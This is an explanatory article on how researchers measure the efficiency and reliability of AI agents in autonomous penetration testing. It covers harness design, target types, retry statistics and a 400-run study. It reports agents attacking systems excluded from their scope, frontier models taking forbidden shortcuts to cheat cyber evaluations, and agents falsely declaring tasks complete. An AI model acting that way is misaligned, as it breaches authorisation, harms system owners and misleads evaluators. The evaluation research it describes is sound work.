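# Efficiency and reliability of AI agents in autonomous penetration testing

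## How an AI agent carries out a penetration test

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out at the owner's request. The testers try to break in as a real intruder would, so that the owner learns which weaknesses an intruder could use and how far into the system each would lead. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) from NIST, the US standards institute, such tests often involve real attacks on live systems and data. Most look for combinations of weaknesses, since two small faults together can give an attacker more access than either would alone. The UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* distinguishes these tests from vulnerability assessments, which find potential weaknesses but don't attack the system to reveal how easy they are to exploit.

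NIST calls penetration testing labour-intensive and says that, given its cost and risk, one test a year may be enough for an organisation. Skilled testers are also scarce. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of the field's first two years, cites an industry estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million security specialists. Since 2023 researchers have therefore tried to hand the job to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, without a human approving each action. Agents can now break into test networks without a human operator. It is harder to establish how many actions and how much time and money a break-in takes, and how often the same agent would succeed again.

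### Permission and scope

A hired tester has permission to break into a system and a thief does not, though their attacks can look the same to the server. A contract to test one system does not permit the tester to enter another. The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on computer crime, involve access "without authorization" or access that exceeds an authorization. The Act also covers attempts. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the permission does not cover.

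The client and testers agree on the limits in writing before testing begins. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes the scope (what the testers may attack) from the rules of engagement (how they may attack it). NIST recommends that the plan list forbidden systems as well as permitted ones, and gives the example of a payroll database too important to risk. If another company runs part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too. The plan also includes the addresses the attacks will come from, so that defenders can tell the test from a real intrusion, and instructions for what the testers should do if they discover an actual intruder.

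A human tester can read such a plan and ask about the unclear parts. An agent typically gets its limits as a few lines of instruction, which it does not always follow. Happe and Cito describe an earlier experiment by Happe's group in which the researchers told several models to attack only the laboratory's own network range. Some attacked systems that the instructions had expressly ruled out. In another case, a model dropped its task and started on an unrelated security problem. These cases are a good reason to run such agents on an isolated network, where keeping them within bounds depends less on whether the model follows instructions.

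### The stages of an attack

The attack has five stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the tester finds out which machines exist, what software they run and where that software might be weak. The tester then uses a weakness or a stolen password to gain access to one machine. This access is often through an ordinary user's account with few rights, so the third stage is to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The tester then moves to other machines, often using passwords or connections found on the first, and so reaches parts of the network that were closed to outsiders. In the last stage, the tester achieves the goal, such as getting a particular file or taking control of the server that manages everyone's accounts.

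Not every test has all five. In an insider test, the client gives the testers an account at the start, and in a test of a single machine, the testers have no other machine to move to.

The tester also returns to earlier stages. NIST's diagram of the process has an arrow from attack back to discovery, because each new foothold reveals more to explore. Many successful exploits yield only a little more information or an account with slightly more access. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, describe the work as a broad search followed by a deeper one along whichever path looks promising, with the tester deciding throughout which paths to drop. An attacker who chooses badly can spend a whole afternoon on a service that has no vulnerability.

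### The agent's loop

A language model reads text and writes text, and can do nothing else by itself. To attack a network it needs a harness, the software around the model that passes on its commands, returns the output, keeps the history and sets the limits. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the goal, the rules, a description of the available tools and the history of the attempt so far.
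2. The model replies with an action, which is one command or one call to a tool.
3. The harness executes the action on a machine connected to the test network and collects the output.
4. The harness adds the action and its output to the history, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the goal is to get a file on the second of two servers. The agent might first scan for machines that respond. The output lists one of them, so the agent checks what software that machine runs, then tries a weakness that fits the software's version. When the attempt fails, the agent adds the failure to the history of earlier actions and outputs, and the model chooses the next action.

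The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit on actions, time, money or text. One attempt, from start to stop, is a run. If a limit or a technical fault ends the run before the agent succeeds or gives up, it is a cut-off run, and it does not show whether the agent would eventually have reached the goal. Some harnesses divide the work among several models, with one planning and others executing, but each model still works through a similar loop.

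Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A short common word is often a single token, while the long strings of letters and digits that security tools print break into many. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The model keeps no record of the run between calls, so the harness has to send the history again every time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries about 100,000, and the hundred calls together total about five million. Once the history outgrows the window, the harness must shorten it, and the model can no longer use whatever the harness leaves out.

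Context windows have grown quickly. Happe and Cito put the typical size at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 could already take up to a million. Operators also pay for tokens, and the cost depends heavily on the model. One prototype in Happe and Cito's review cost between $0.10 and $11.64 to run with different models. They say that a bill of thousands of dollars for a few hours is "not unheard of" with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer.

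The same loop can be used to write software or book a flight, and the knowledge of how to attack comes from the model. Happe and Cito offer an explanation for why general-purpose models have so much of this knowledge, though they call it speculation and base it partly on one author's 13 years as a professional tester. They argue that much of a tester's work consists of recognising familiar patterns. Corporate networks resemble one another (over 90 per cent of the Global Fortune 1000 use the same Microsoft system to manage accounts), and models learn from the many public write-ups that explain step by step how somebody broke into something. Models also cope with misleading output, and an invented fact does less harm in penetration testing than in ordinary programming, because human testers try out wrong guesses too.

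The last point seems too generous. Every wrong guess uses an action and some tokens, and on a real network, as Happe and Cito point out elsewhere in the review, a failed attack can lock an account or crash a server. The rest of the argument implies that agents should do best on targets that resemble published ones, which researchers can test. The review mentions one such result from AutoPenBench, a 2024 benchmark on which models solved challenges when similar ones were well documented in public. Success rates therefore mean little without a description of the targets.

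### Four kinds of target

An abstract network simulation is a program that keeps a table of imaginary machines, the links between them and their weaknesses. It contains no real software for the agent to attack. The agent picks a move from a short menu, and the program looks up the result. Runs take little computation, and in a small enough simulation the researcher can work out the shortest route to the goal. This makes simulations useful for counting wasted moves and comparing planning methods. They don't test whether the agent could carry out any of those moves on an actual computer.

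Capture-the-flag puzzles use real software, usually with a single flaw. The solver exploits the flaw to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. A puzzle shows whether an agent can recognise and use a given type of flaw. It tests search poorly, because the designer has guaranteed that a solution exists and has usually provided only one path to it. Deng and colleagues observe that a real system may have no exploitable weakness, or may require a wide search to find one. Puzzles are also short. In the collection of 104 web puzzles that Deng and colleagues used, a solution typically takes one to three steps.

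Single vulnerable machines come from training platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub. The agent has to explore the machine, get in and then raise its privileges. The harder machines also contain decoys, which are services that look weak but lead nowhere. These targets can be used to test whether an agent links one stage to the next and whether it gives up on a dead end, but not whether it can move between machines.

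To test an agent on all five stages of an attack, researchers need a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines that they can attack safely. Game of Active Directory, a public range with five Windows machines, requires chains of five to ten steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs larger ranges. Ranges are still simpler than real networks. Deng and colleagues call Game of Active Directory the current benchmark closest to a real company network, but add that it leaves out time pressure and the deception of employees.

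A different penetration-testing system came first on each kind of target when the researchers ran five existing systems with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted the best of three attempts. The systems solved between 40 and 49 per cent of the web puzzles and took over between four and eight of the 13 single machines. On the five-machine network, four systems captured one machine and the fifth, Cochise, captured two. Cochise specialises in Windows company networks, and it took over the fewest single machines.

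### From chat assistant to autonomous agent

The best-known early system, PentestGPT, kept a human in the loop. Its designers, Deng, Liu and colleagues (*PentestGPT*, 2024), first tested three chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) on 13 practice machines. The chatbot suggested each step, and a certified tester carried it out exactly, even when it was plainly wrong, and reported the result back. GPT-4 completed five of the machines but none of the hard ones. The chatbots failed most often because they lost track of the test. Their context windows held at most 32,000 tokens, and a single scanning tool could print thousands, so early findings dropped out. Even when the history still fitted, the chatbots focused on the latest findings. One machine required combining two services, and GPT-4 found the weakness in the first but never connected it to the second. PentestGPT was designed to address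 this by using one model session to keep an outline of the whole test up to date and another to work out the individual steps. With GPT-4, it completed eight of the 13 machines, again none of the hard ones. On ten newer machines, it succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts, spread across five machines (the paper's own totals vary between four and six).

Happe and Cito trace the first agent that acted alone to July 2023, a month before PentestGPT appeared, when Happe's group let a model raise its own privileges on one deliberately weak Linux machine. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues extended the targets to websites. Their prototype was also the first in the review to use function calling, which lets a model request an action in a fixed format that a harness can execute directly. By early 2025, researchers were testing agents on whole networks, including a replica of a company's Windows system.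 Happe and Cito conclude that the models were capable but unreliable, since the same agent on the same network would find different ways in from one run to the next. They report a similar pattern in the search for unknown flaws, where the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 the same code 100 times and it found the flaw in eight runs. Repeating a run until it works is the obvious remedy, but it takes time and money, and in a covert test it gives the defenders more chances to notice.

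These early results no longer describe current systems. When Deng and colleagues retested the original PentestGPT design for their 2026 paper, it solved 27 per cent of the web puzzles with GPT-4o and 42 per cent with GPT-5, and gained control of five and seven of the 13 machines respectively. They argue that much of the early engineering made up for limits that newer models no longer have, such as small context windows, and that the differences between designs therefore shrink as models improve. Their figures support this only mildly, as the gap between the best and worst of the five systems on the puzzles narrowed from 12 percentage points to nine. Design still matters, since a later version of PentestGPT, which also used even newer models, gained control of 12 of the 13 machines.

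## How efficiency and reliability are measured

Deng and colleagues compared five penetration-testing systems by their best of three attempts at each target. An agent that takes over a machine in half its runs has an 87.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three runs, so it looks close to dependable under that rule. If they had counted only the machines that a system took over in all three attempts, the same agent would have scored 12.5 per cent.

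### The basic measures

The success rate is the share of runs that reach the stated goal. A run that stops one action short of the goal counts the same as one that never got into the first machine. The success rate also doesn't show how the agent behaved during the run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

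Counting milestones gives agents partial credit for unfinished runs. AISI divides one of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, into 32 milestones, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores each run on that range by the proportion of milestones completed. But the designers decide how to divide the range, and some milestones take far more work than others, so an agent that completes 16 has not necessarily done half the work. An average of 16 across ten runs could also mean that all ten got stuck at the same obstacle, or that five completed every milestone and five completed none.

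Efficiency can be measured by the number of actions an agent takes, which doesn't depend on the speed of the computer or the price of the model. But actions vary in size. If one agent checks 50 machines with 50 commands and another writes a short program that checks them all with one command, the second looks 50 times as efficient on that part of the job.

Clock time matters most to defenders, because it limits how long they have to respond. It includes the time the model takes to write and the tools take to run, plus any delay at the company that hosts the model. The same sequence of actions can therefore take longer when that company's servers are busy.

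Tokens are a closer measure of computing work, but people count them in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues set budgets that cover everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but measure efficiency in output tokens alone. The two counts differ greatly because the harness resends the history on every turn. In the earlier example of 100 calls and about five million tokens, the model wrote at most 100,000.

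Operators ultimately care about cost in dollars, but that depends on both the agent's token use and the developer's prices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares the cost of successful runs by two OpenAI models, assuming the same price per token for both. This isolates the difference in token use but no longer shows what an attacker would pay.

### Failed and cut-off runs

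Completion time is undefined for a run that never reaches the goal, so an average completion time leaves out the hours spent on failed runs. Dividing total running time by the number of successes includes those hours, and can rank agents differently. Suppose two agents each make ten runs, with a limit of ten hours per run. The first succeeds three times, after two, three and four hours, and reaches the limit in the other seven runs. The second succeeds nine times, after five hours on average, and reaches the limit once. The first agent has the shorter average completion time, at three hours against five. But it ran for 79 hours in total, or about 26 hours per success, while the second ran for 55 hours, or about six hours per success.

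The average completion time can also get worse as an agent improves. For example, it would rise if the first agent had more time and turned some of its failures into successes after 15 hours.

Token use is also hard to compare across models that solve different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measure tokens per solution only on tasks that a model solved in at least two of five runs. A newer model may solve harder tasks that take more tokens, which raises its average, while an older model's average leaves those tasks out because it failed them. To check for this, they repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had solved. Newer models still needed fewer output tokens on the capture-the-flag puzzles.

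A better summary keeps every run and gives the share that has succeeded by each point. McFadyen and colleagues draw this curve against tokens used:

S(t) = runs that have succeeded by t ÷ all runs

A failed run counts toward the total number of runs but not toward the successes. If the success rate is still rising at the token limit, a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, since these need the most tokens, so failures on them may be due to the limit rather than the agent's ability.

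A run cut off by a technical fault needs different treatment from one that reaches its time limit. An agent that reaches a ten-hour limit did not succeed within ten hours, but one stopped by an outage after two hours might have succeeded in the remaining eight. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) describes a batch of 100 runs in which 61 succeeded and outages at the model's provider cut off the other 39. The success rate is 61 per cent if the outages count as failures and 100 per cent if the analyst drops them. Neither is a good estimate. The first counts the provider's outages against the agent, and the second gives too much weight to quick runs, because an outage is more likely to interrupt a long run.

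A claim of success in "every completed run" needs to be accompanied by the number of runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) uses the phrase for GPT-6 Astra's results on one network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 successes in 11 completed runs, plus a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault ended.

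### Retrying and relying on every run

Let p be the success rate on a given target, and suppose that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the next. Four quantities follow:

- The expected number of runs up to and including the first success is 1/p.
- The expected cost per success is c/p, where c is the mean cost of a run.
- The chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
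- The chance of success in all k runs is p^k.

If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then N runs cost about cN and produce about pN successes, so each success costs about c/p. The average has to include failed runs, which are often the most expensive because they continue until they hit the limit. It also has to be a mean, because a few very long runs can raise the total cost a lot without changing the median.

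With a success probability of p = 0.3 per run and a mean cost of $100 per run, an operator needs 3.3 runs on average for a first success, at a cost of about $333. The chance that five runs all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 per cent.

The first figure matters to an attacker who can retry, since one success is enough, while the second matters to anyone who relies on every run. A company that replaced its annual penetration test with a single run of this agent would usually get a report that found no way in, and might conclude that its network was secure. An agent needs a success rate of about 98 per cent per run to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

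Researchers usually write the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts as pass@k, and the probability that it succeeds in all k as pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because these agents have to get the same request right every time.

The assumption that runs are independent is easiest to justify in a laboratory, where researchers can restore the network after each run. On a real network, a locked account or an alerted defender can make the next attempt harder. Runs can also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool in the harness, in which case more attempts help much less than the formula predicts.

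The formulas also apply to one target at a time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Putting its average success rate of 35 per cent into the formulas with k = 5 gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one success and a 0.5 per cent chance of five successes. Applying the formulas to each group of tasks separately and taking the weighted average gives 75 per cent and 8 per cent. Using the single average therefore overstates how much retries help and understates how consistent the agent is.

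The effect can be very large in real data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for models that attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, would have been close to zero. It was 47 per cent, because the model solved many tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had the highest pass@20, solving 94 per cent of tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18 per cent. The tasks did not involve attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a set of hacking puzzles.

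Cost and time also vary between runs. A common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which allows comparison of cheap and expensive agents. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) ran each task three times and found a coefficient of 0.45 for the cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so its costs typically differed from the mean by almost half. Claude Code solved 75 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts. Three attempts are a weak test of consistency, however, because an agent that solves a task 70 per cent of the time will succeed in all three about a third of the time.

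### How much a small sample can show

All these formulas assume that p is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from at most a handful of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many agent scores rest on a single run and that researchers rarely state how many runs they did.

The textbook margin of error uses the observed rate to work out its own uncertainty. This breaks down at the extremes, because an agent that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs gets a margin of zero, as if its success were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true rate q against the result. With an observed rate p̂ in n runs, the 95 per cent interval contains each q for which

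|p̂ − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

The interval contains the possible true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the observed rate p̂ is 1 and the condition on the true rate q simplifies to q ≥ 12/(12 + 1.96²), or about 76 per cent. Over many experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

Three published results show how wide these intervals are. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 in 10 from its cyber ranges, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 of 12 on the same test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 11. The last two columns of the table give the values of the formulas above at both ends of each interval.

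| Result | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval | Expected runs to first success | Chance of five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | 1.7 to 9.3 | under 0.01% to 8% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.3% to 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% | 1 to 1.3 | 25% to 100% |

An agent that succeeds in all 12 test runs could still have only a one-in-four chance of succeeding five times in a row. Small samples give a much better estimate of the cost of a first success than of repeated success, because raising the per-run success rate p to the fifth power magnifies any error in it.

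The first two intervals overlap from 31 to 60 per cent, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence that one agent is better. If two equally good agents had nine successes in 20 runs between them, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37 per cent of the time by chance. The intervals also depend on how cut-off runs are counted. GPT-6 Astra's interval starts at 74 per cent if the interrupted twelfth run is left out and at 65 per cent if it counts as a failure.

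Halving the width of the confidence interval around a success rate takes about four times as many runs. Erdem puts the margin of error at about ten percentage points either way for 100 runs and a success rate near one half.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Most researchers choose the number of runs in advance. They may spend money on tasks whose success rate is already clear and have too little left to settle the uncertain ones. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a free tool that determines during testing whether more runs are needed. It does not cut short a run already under way.

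After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability, given the data and the tool's statistical assumptions. It stops when this interval is narrow enough. The default probability is 97 per cent, and a typical target width is five percentage points, or 2.5 either way. The tool applies this rule to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks. For a group, it combines the results while allowing some tasks to be harder than others. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. This saves money, but the interval may still be wide.

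A dangerous ability may first appear as one success in several hundred attempts, so optstop requires more runs when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent. It does this by multiplying the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. Pilditch completed every planned attempt, then checked what the score would have been if optstop had ended the test early. Stopping early would have skipped between 57 and 97 per cent of the attempts, and the early scores differed from the full ones by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

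Those tests used public collections of mathematics problems, science questions and writing tasks. A cyber range is much less suited to optstop because it has one target, a yes-or-no result and perhaps ten runs. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would need roughly 1,600 runs to reach an interval five points wide. Researchers who test on ranges have to accept far less precision, and optstop will probably save them more on large sets of puzzles.

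### Which successes count

An agent can reach the goal by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines as taking an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used another language model to search the records of its cyber tests for cheating, and checked that model against examples that people had identified by hand.

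All five models cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If those runs were independent, the Wilson interval is about 11 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 6 to 11 per cent for Mythos Preview. The three models in between are too close to rank. The rates are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed cases.

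They are also rates of attempted cheating, which does not always produce a false success. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing a capability result and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated its figures. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed the centre's older records and found that at least 4.8 per cent of the runs on one internal cyber benchmark, and 0.3 per cent on another, had reached a solution by cheating.

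Suppose that 40 of 100 runs reach the goal, ten of them by a forbidden shortcut. The success rate is 40 per cent if researchers count those ten as successes, 30 per cent if they count them as failures, and 33 per cent (30 out of 90) if they discard them. The choice matters more for anyone who needs every run to succeed, because the chance of five successes in a row is 1 per cent at the highest rate and 0.2 per cent at the lowest.

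Whether to count a run that used a shortcut as a success depends partly on the shortcut. If the agent exploited a flaw in the test's own equipment, the run is no evidence of its skill as an attacker, because no real network would have that flaw. If the agent reached the goal through a machine that the rules had put off limits, it did something that would breach a hired tester's contract, but the same route would have worked for a criminal. Reports are most useful when they give the number of such runs separately, so that readers can calculate the success rate that fits their question.

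An agent's measured performance can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which it cheated. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

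## How much results vary between identical runs

Researchers have usually run each agent only a few times. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed the early experiments and found that those reporting a number used between one and ten runs per model, most often five. Five runs can give a badly misleading picture of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 56 per cent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding at most once in five runs, and a better than one-in-four chance of succeeding at least four times. Erdem, an independent researcher, ran each of four models 100 times against the same target, all within 60 hours in March 2026.

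### The 400-run study

The target was a rented server with three deliberately weak services: a web shop with a flaw that exposed its database, a remote-login service with an easily guessed password, and a file server, open to anyone, that held a file of login details. Every model got the same prompt, which described the test as authorised, named suitable tools and listed the stages to work through. The harness allowed 25 iterations, usually with one command each, and stopped any command that ran longer than five minutes. A run succeeded if the agent broke into all three services.

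| Model | Successful runs out of 100 | Mean iterations | Distinct attack sequences | Median share of clock time spent on model inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 16.15 | 48 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 11.35 | 28 | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 24.01 | 98 | 11.3% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 11.84 | 69 | 31.1% |

Even at Gemini's rate, an agent would succeed in five runs out of five only 44 per cent of the time.

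An attack sequence here is the order of stages in a run, such as reconnaissance, then the web shop, then the login service. GPT-4o-mini rarely repeated a sequence, and its 56 successful runs all followed different ones, so an agent can vary its route a great deal and still reach the goal. But the number of different sequences partly reflects the length of the runs. Each sequence appears to include the stage at every iteration. If so, one extra turn on the web shop makes a new sequence, and longer runs have more chances to differ.

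The 100 runs took about five and a half hours with qwen and 21 hours with GPT-4o-mini, or roughly 3 and 12 minutes per run, including short pauses between runs. The models' computation took up a small part of this time. Most of the rest went on tools, especially attempts to copy the shop's whole database, which often ran into the five-minute limit. Differences in clock time therefore depend more on which tools a model chose than on how fast it generates text.

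All four models first broke in at a similar point. Among runs that broke into anything, Gemini and Claude took four iterations on average, qwen 5.6 and GPT-4o-mini 6.0. Erdem estimates that this takes 15 to 30 seconds and suggests that a defender who spots the first scan has about 30 seconds to react. A new attacker would probably need longer, because the tool that tested the web shop saved its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs could reuse them. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds at the fourth iteration, when Gemini and Claude usually got in.

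Because of the saved results, the runs were also not fully independent. Erdem did not rebuild the server after each run either. Claude and then qwen attacked one copy, and Gemini and then GPT-4o-mini attacked a second, so anything one run changed could have affected later runs, including the next model's.

### How each model failed

| How the run ended | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
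| Broke into all three services | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| Declared the job finished too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Gave up within three iterations | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reached the cap without full success | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |
| Provider outages | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

qwen usually stopped too soon. In 51 of its 52 premature endings it had broken into one or two services, most often the file server, and then declared the attack complete. In the other it had broken into nothing. A higher cap would not have helped in these runs, but a harness that rejected the claim until the agent had tried every service might have.

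GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem. It reached the cap in 72 runs. In 49 of those, it had already broken into all three services but kept looking for more to do until the harness stopped it. Of the 28 runs it ended itself, 21 ended too early, so it correctly declared the job finished in only seven of the 100 runs. (The paper's limitations section says that no run ended with such a declaration, which contradicts the paper's own results.) The mean of 24.01 iterations is therefore a poor measure of how much work the break-ins took.

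Gemini's eight early failures all came during reconnaissance. The server did not respond to the usual check for whether a machine is on, so the first scan reported that it seemed to be down. In those eight runs, Gemini accepted this result and stopped. In every run that got past reconnaissance, it broke into at least two services. qwen's results varied much more. It broke into no services in 21 runs, one in 18 runs and two in 36 runs.

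All of Claude's failures came from outages at Anthropic, its provider. Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of the 1,135 requests, and the harness did not retry them. In 32 runs these errors made up at least 30 per cent of the recorded stages, and most of those runs ended after about three iterations. Seven more runs failed after occasional errors.

### Problems with the comparison

In an earlier draft, Erdem mistook these outages for refusals and reported that Claude refused to attack in 42 per cent of runs. The harness had given both the same label. Erdem later checked the logs and found that every supposed refusal was the same error message. The errors arrived after about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds, and in one run Claude had attacked the server for four iterations before the error appeared. None of the other models refused either. However, all 400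 runs used a prompt that described the test as authorised, so the study can't show what the models would do without that assurance.

The outages also distort the ranking. They affected 42 of Claude's runs, three of which still succeeded. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without a provider outage. Even allowing for the bias towards quick runs, this suggests that Claude was at least as dependable as Gemini, which had no outages and failed 15 times.

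The outages also largely explain Claude's lower mean number of iterations. Erdem compares run lengths using Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of runs, one from each model, this is the share in which the first model's run was longer minus the share in which it was shorter. It ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that neither model tends to have longer runs. Claude's runs tend to be shorter than Gemini's when all runs are counted (−0.28), but the difference is negligible among successful runs (+0.07). Claude's successful runs averaged 16.1 iterations, while its runs dominated by outages averaged 3.2. The gap between qwen and Gemini shrinks in the same way, from −0.38 to −0.07.

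GPT-4o-mini's runs remain much longer than Claude's in the same test, with a value of −0.99 for Claude against GPT-4o-mini. Erdem interprets this as a real difference in behaviour, and it is, but the difference is mostly in when the models stop. Of GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs, 49 continued to the cap after compromising the third and last service. Comparing efficiency would require the iteration at which each run compromised that service.

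The models also ran at different temperatures, the setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. Erdem meant to use 0.3 for all four, but the harness sent Anthropic no value, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. The higher temperature should make Claude's runs more varied, and Erdem treats Claude's 28 sequences as an upper bound on what it would produce at 0.3. That seems wrong, because the outages made 32 runs follow the same short sequence, which lowered the count. Erdem rightly leaves Claude out of the comparison of variety.

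qwen found login details on the file server and tried them on the login service in 57 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49, but Claude and Gemini never did. The order of attack is a simpler explanation for this than memory. qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually started with the file server. Claude and Gemini usually started with the web shop and guessed the login password before they reached the file server, so they had no stolen details to try. The harness kept qwen's whole history but only about the last five exchanges for the other three models, so memory would not explain why GPT-4o-mini differed from Claude and Gemini.

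The harness also sent automatic prompts to every model. If three replies in a row began with the same text, it prompted the model to stop repeating itself and move on. It sent a similar prompt if the model spent three turns on one service. Other prompts restated the required format or warned about commands with unfilled placeholders. These prompts probably raised the success rates, and they affected the sequences that Erdem counted. An agent without them could get stuck more often.

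Gemini's first place also depends on a generous definition of a break-in. The file server counted as broken into once the agent had listed its files, and the web shop once a tool had confirmed the flaw. Gemini listed the server's files in 85 runs but downloaded them in only 32 and read the login details in two. qwen, which came last, read the login details in 60 runs. If the goal had been to read those details, qwen would have come first and Gemini last.

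Erdem describes the three commercial models as frontier models, but Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini are small, cheap versions and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. The fourth is a 14-billion-parameter model that ran locally. The target was also easy, because all three weaknesses were standard, nobody was defending the server, and the agent never had to move to a second machine. The percentages therefore don't show how current models would do on a company network. The study is more useful for showing how much researchers can miss with a small number of runs, and how easily they can mistake an equipment fault for a property of the model.

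### Why identical runs diverge

A language model generates text one token at a time. At any temperature above zero, it draws each token partly at random, using the probabilities it has assigned to the possible choices. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small difference can change everything after it. An agent that happens to check the file server first may find a password that changes the rest of its attack.

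*Agentic Security* (2026) discusses this problem in an automated security scanner. Two customers had complained that repeated scans of the same code gave different numbers of findings. The paper's explanation treats each choice as a biased coin. Suppose that a run contains L choices, and that each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way in two runs. The probability that both runs follow the same path is then at most

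κ^L

With κ at 0.95, two runs of 20 choices follow the same path at most 36 per cent of the time, and two runs of 100 choices at most 0.6 per cent. Lowering the temperature raises κ a little, but even at 0.97 the limit for 100 choices would be only about 5 per cent. Taking choices away from the model, for example by having the harness always start with the same scan, helps much more. Runs that follow different paths can still produce the same result, as GPT-4o-mini's successful runs did.

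The largest study of how runs diverge, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used programming tasks. It tested three open-weight models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on each of 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. For DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

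Two runs of the same task can diverge even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged at a median of 56 tokens. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, another model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

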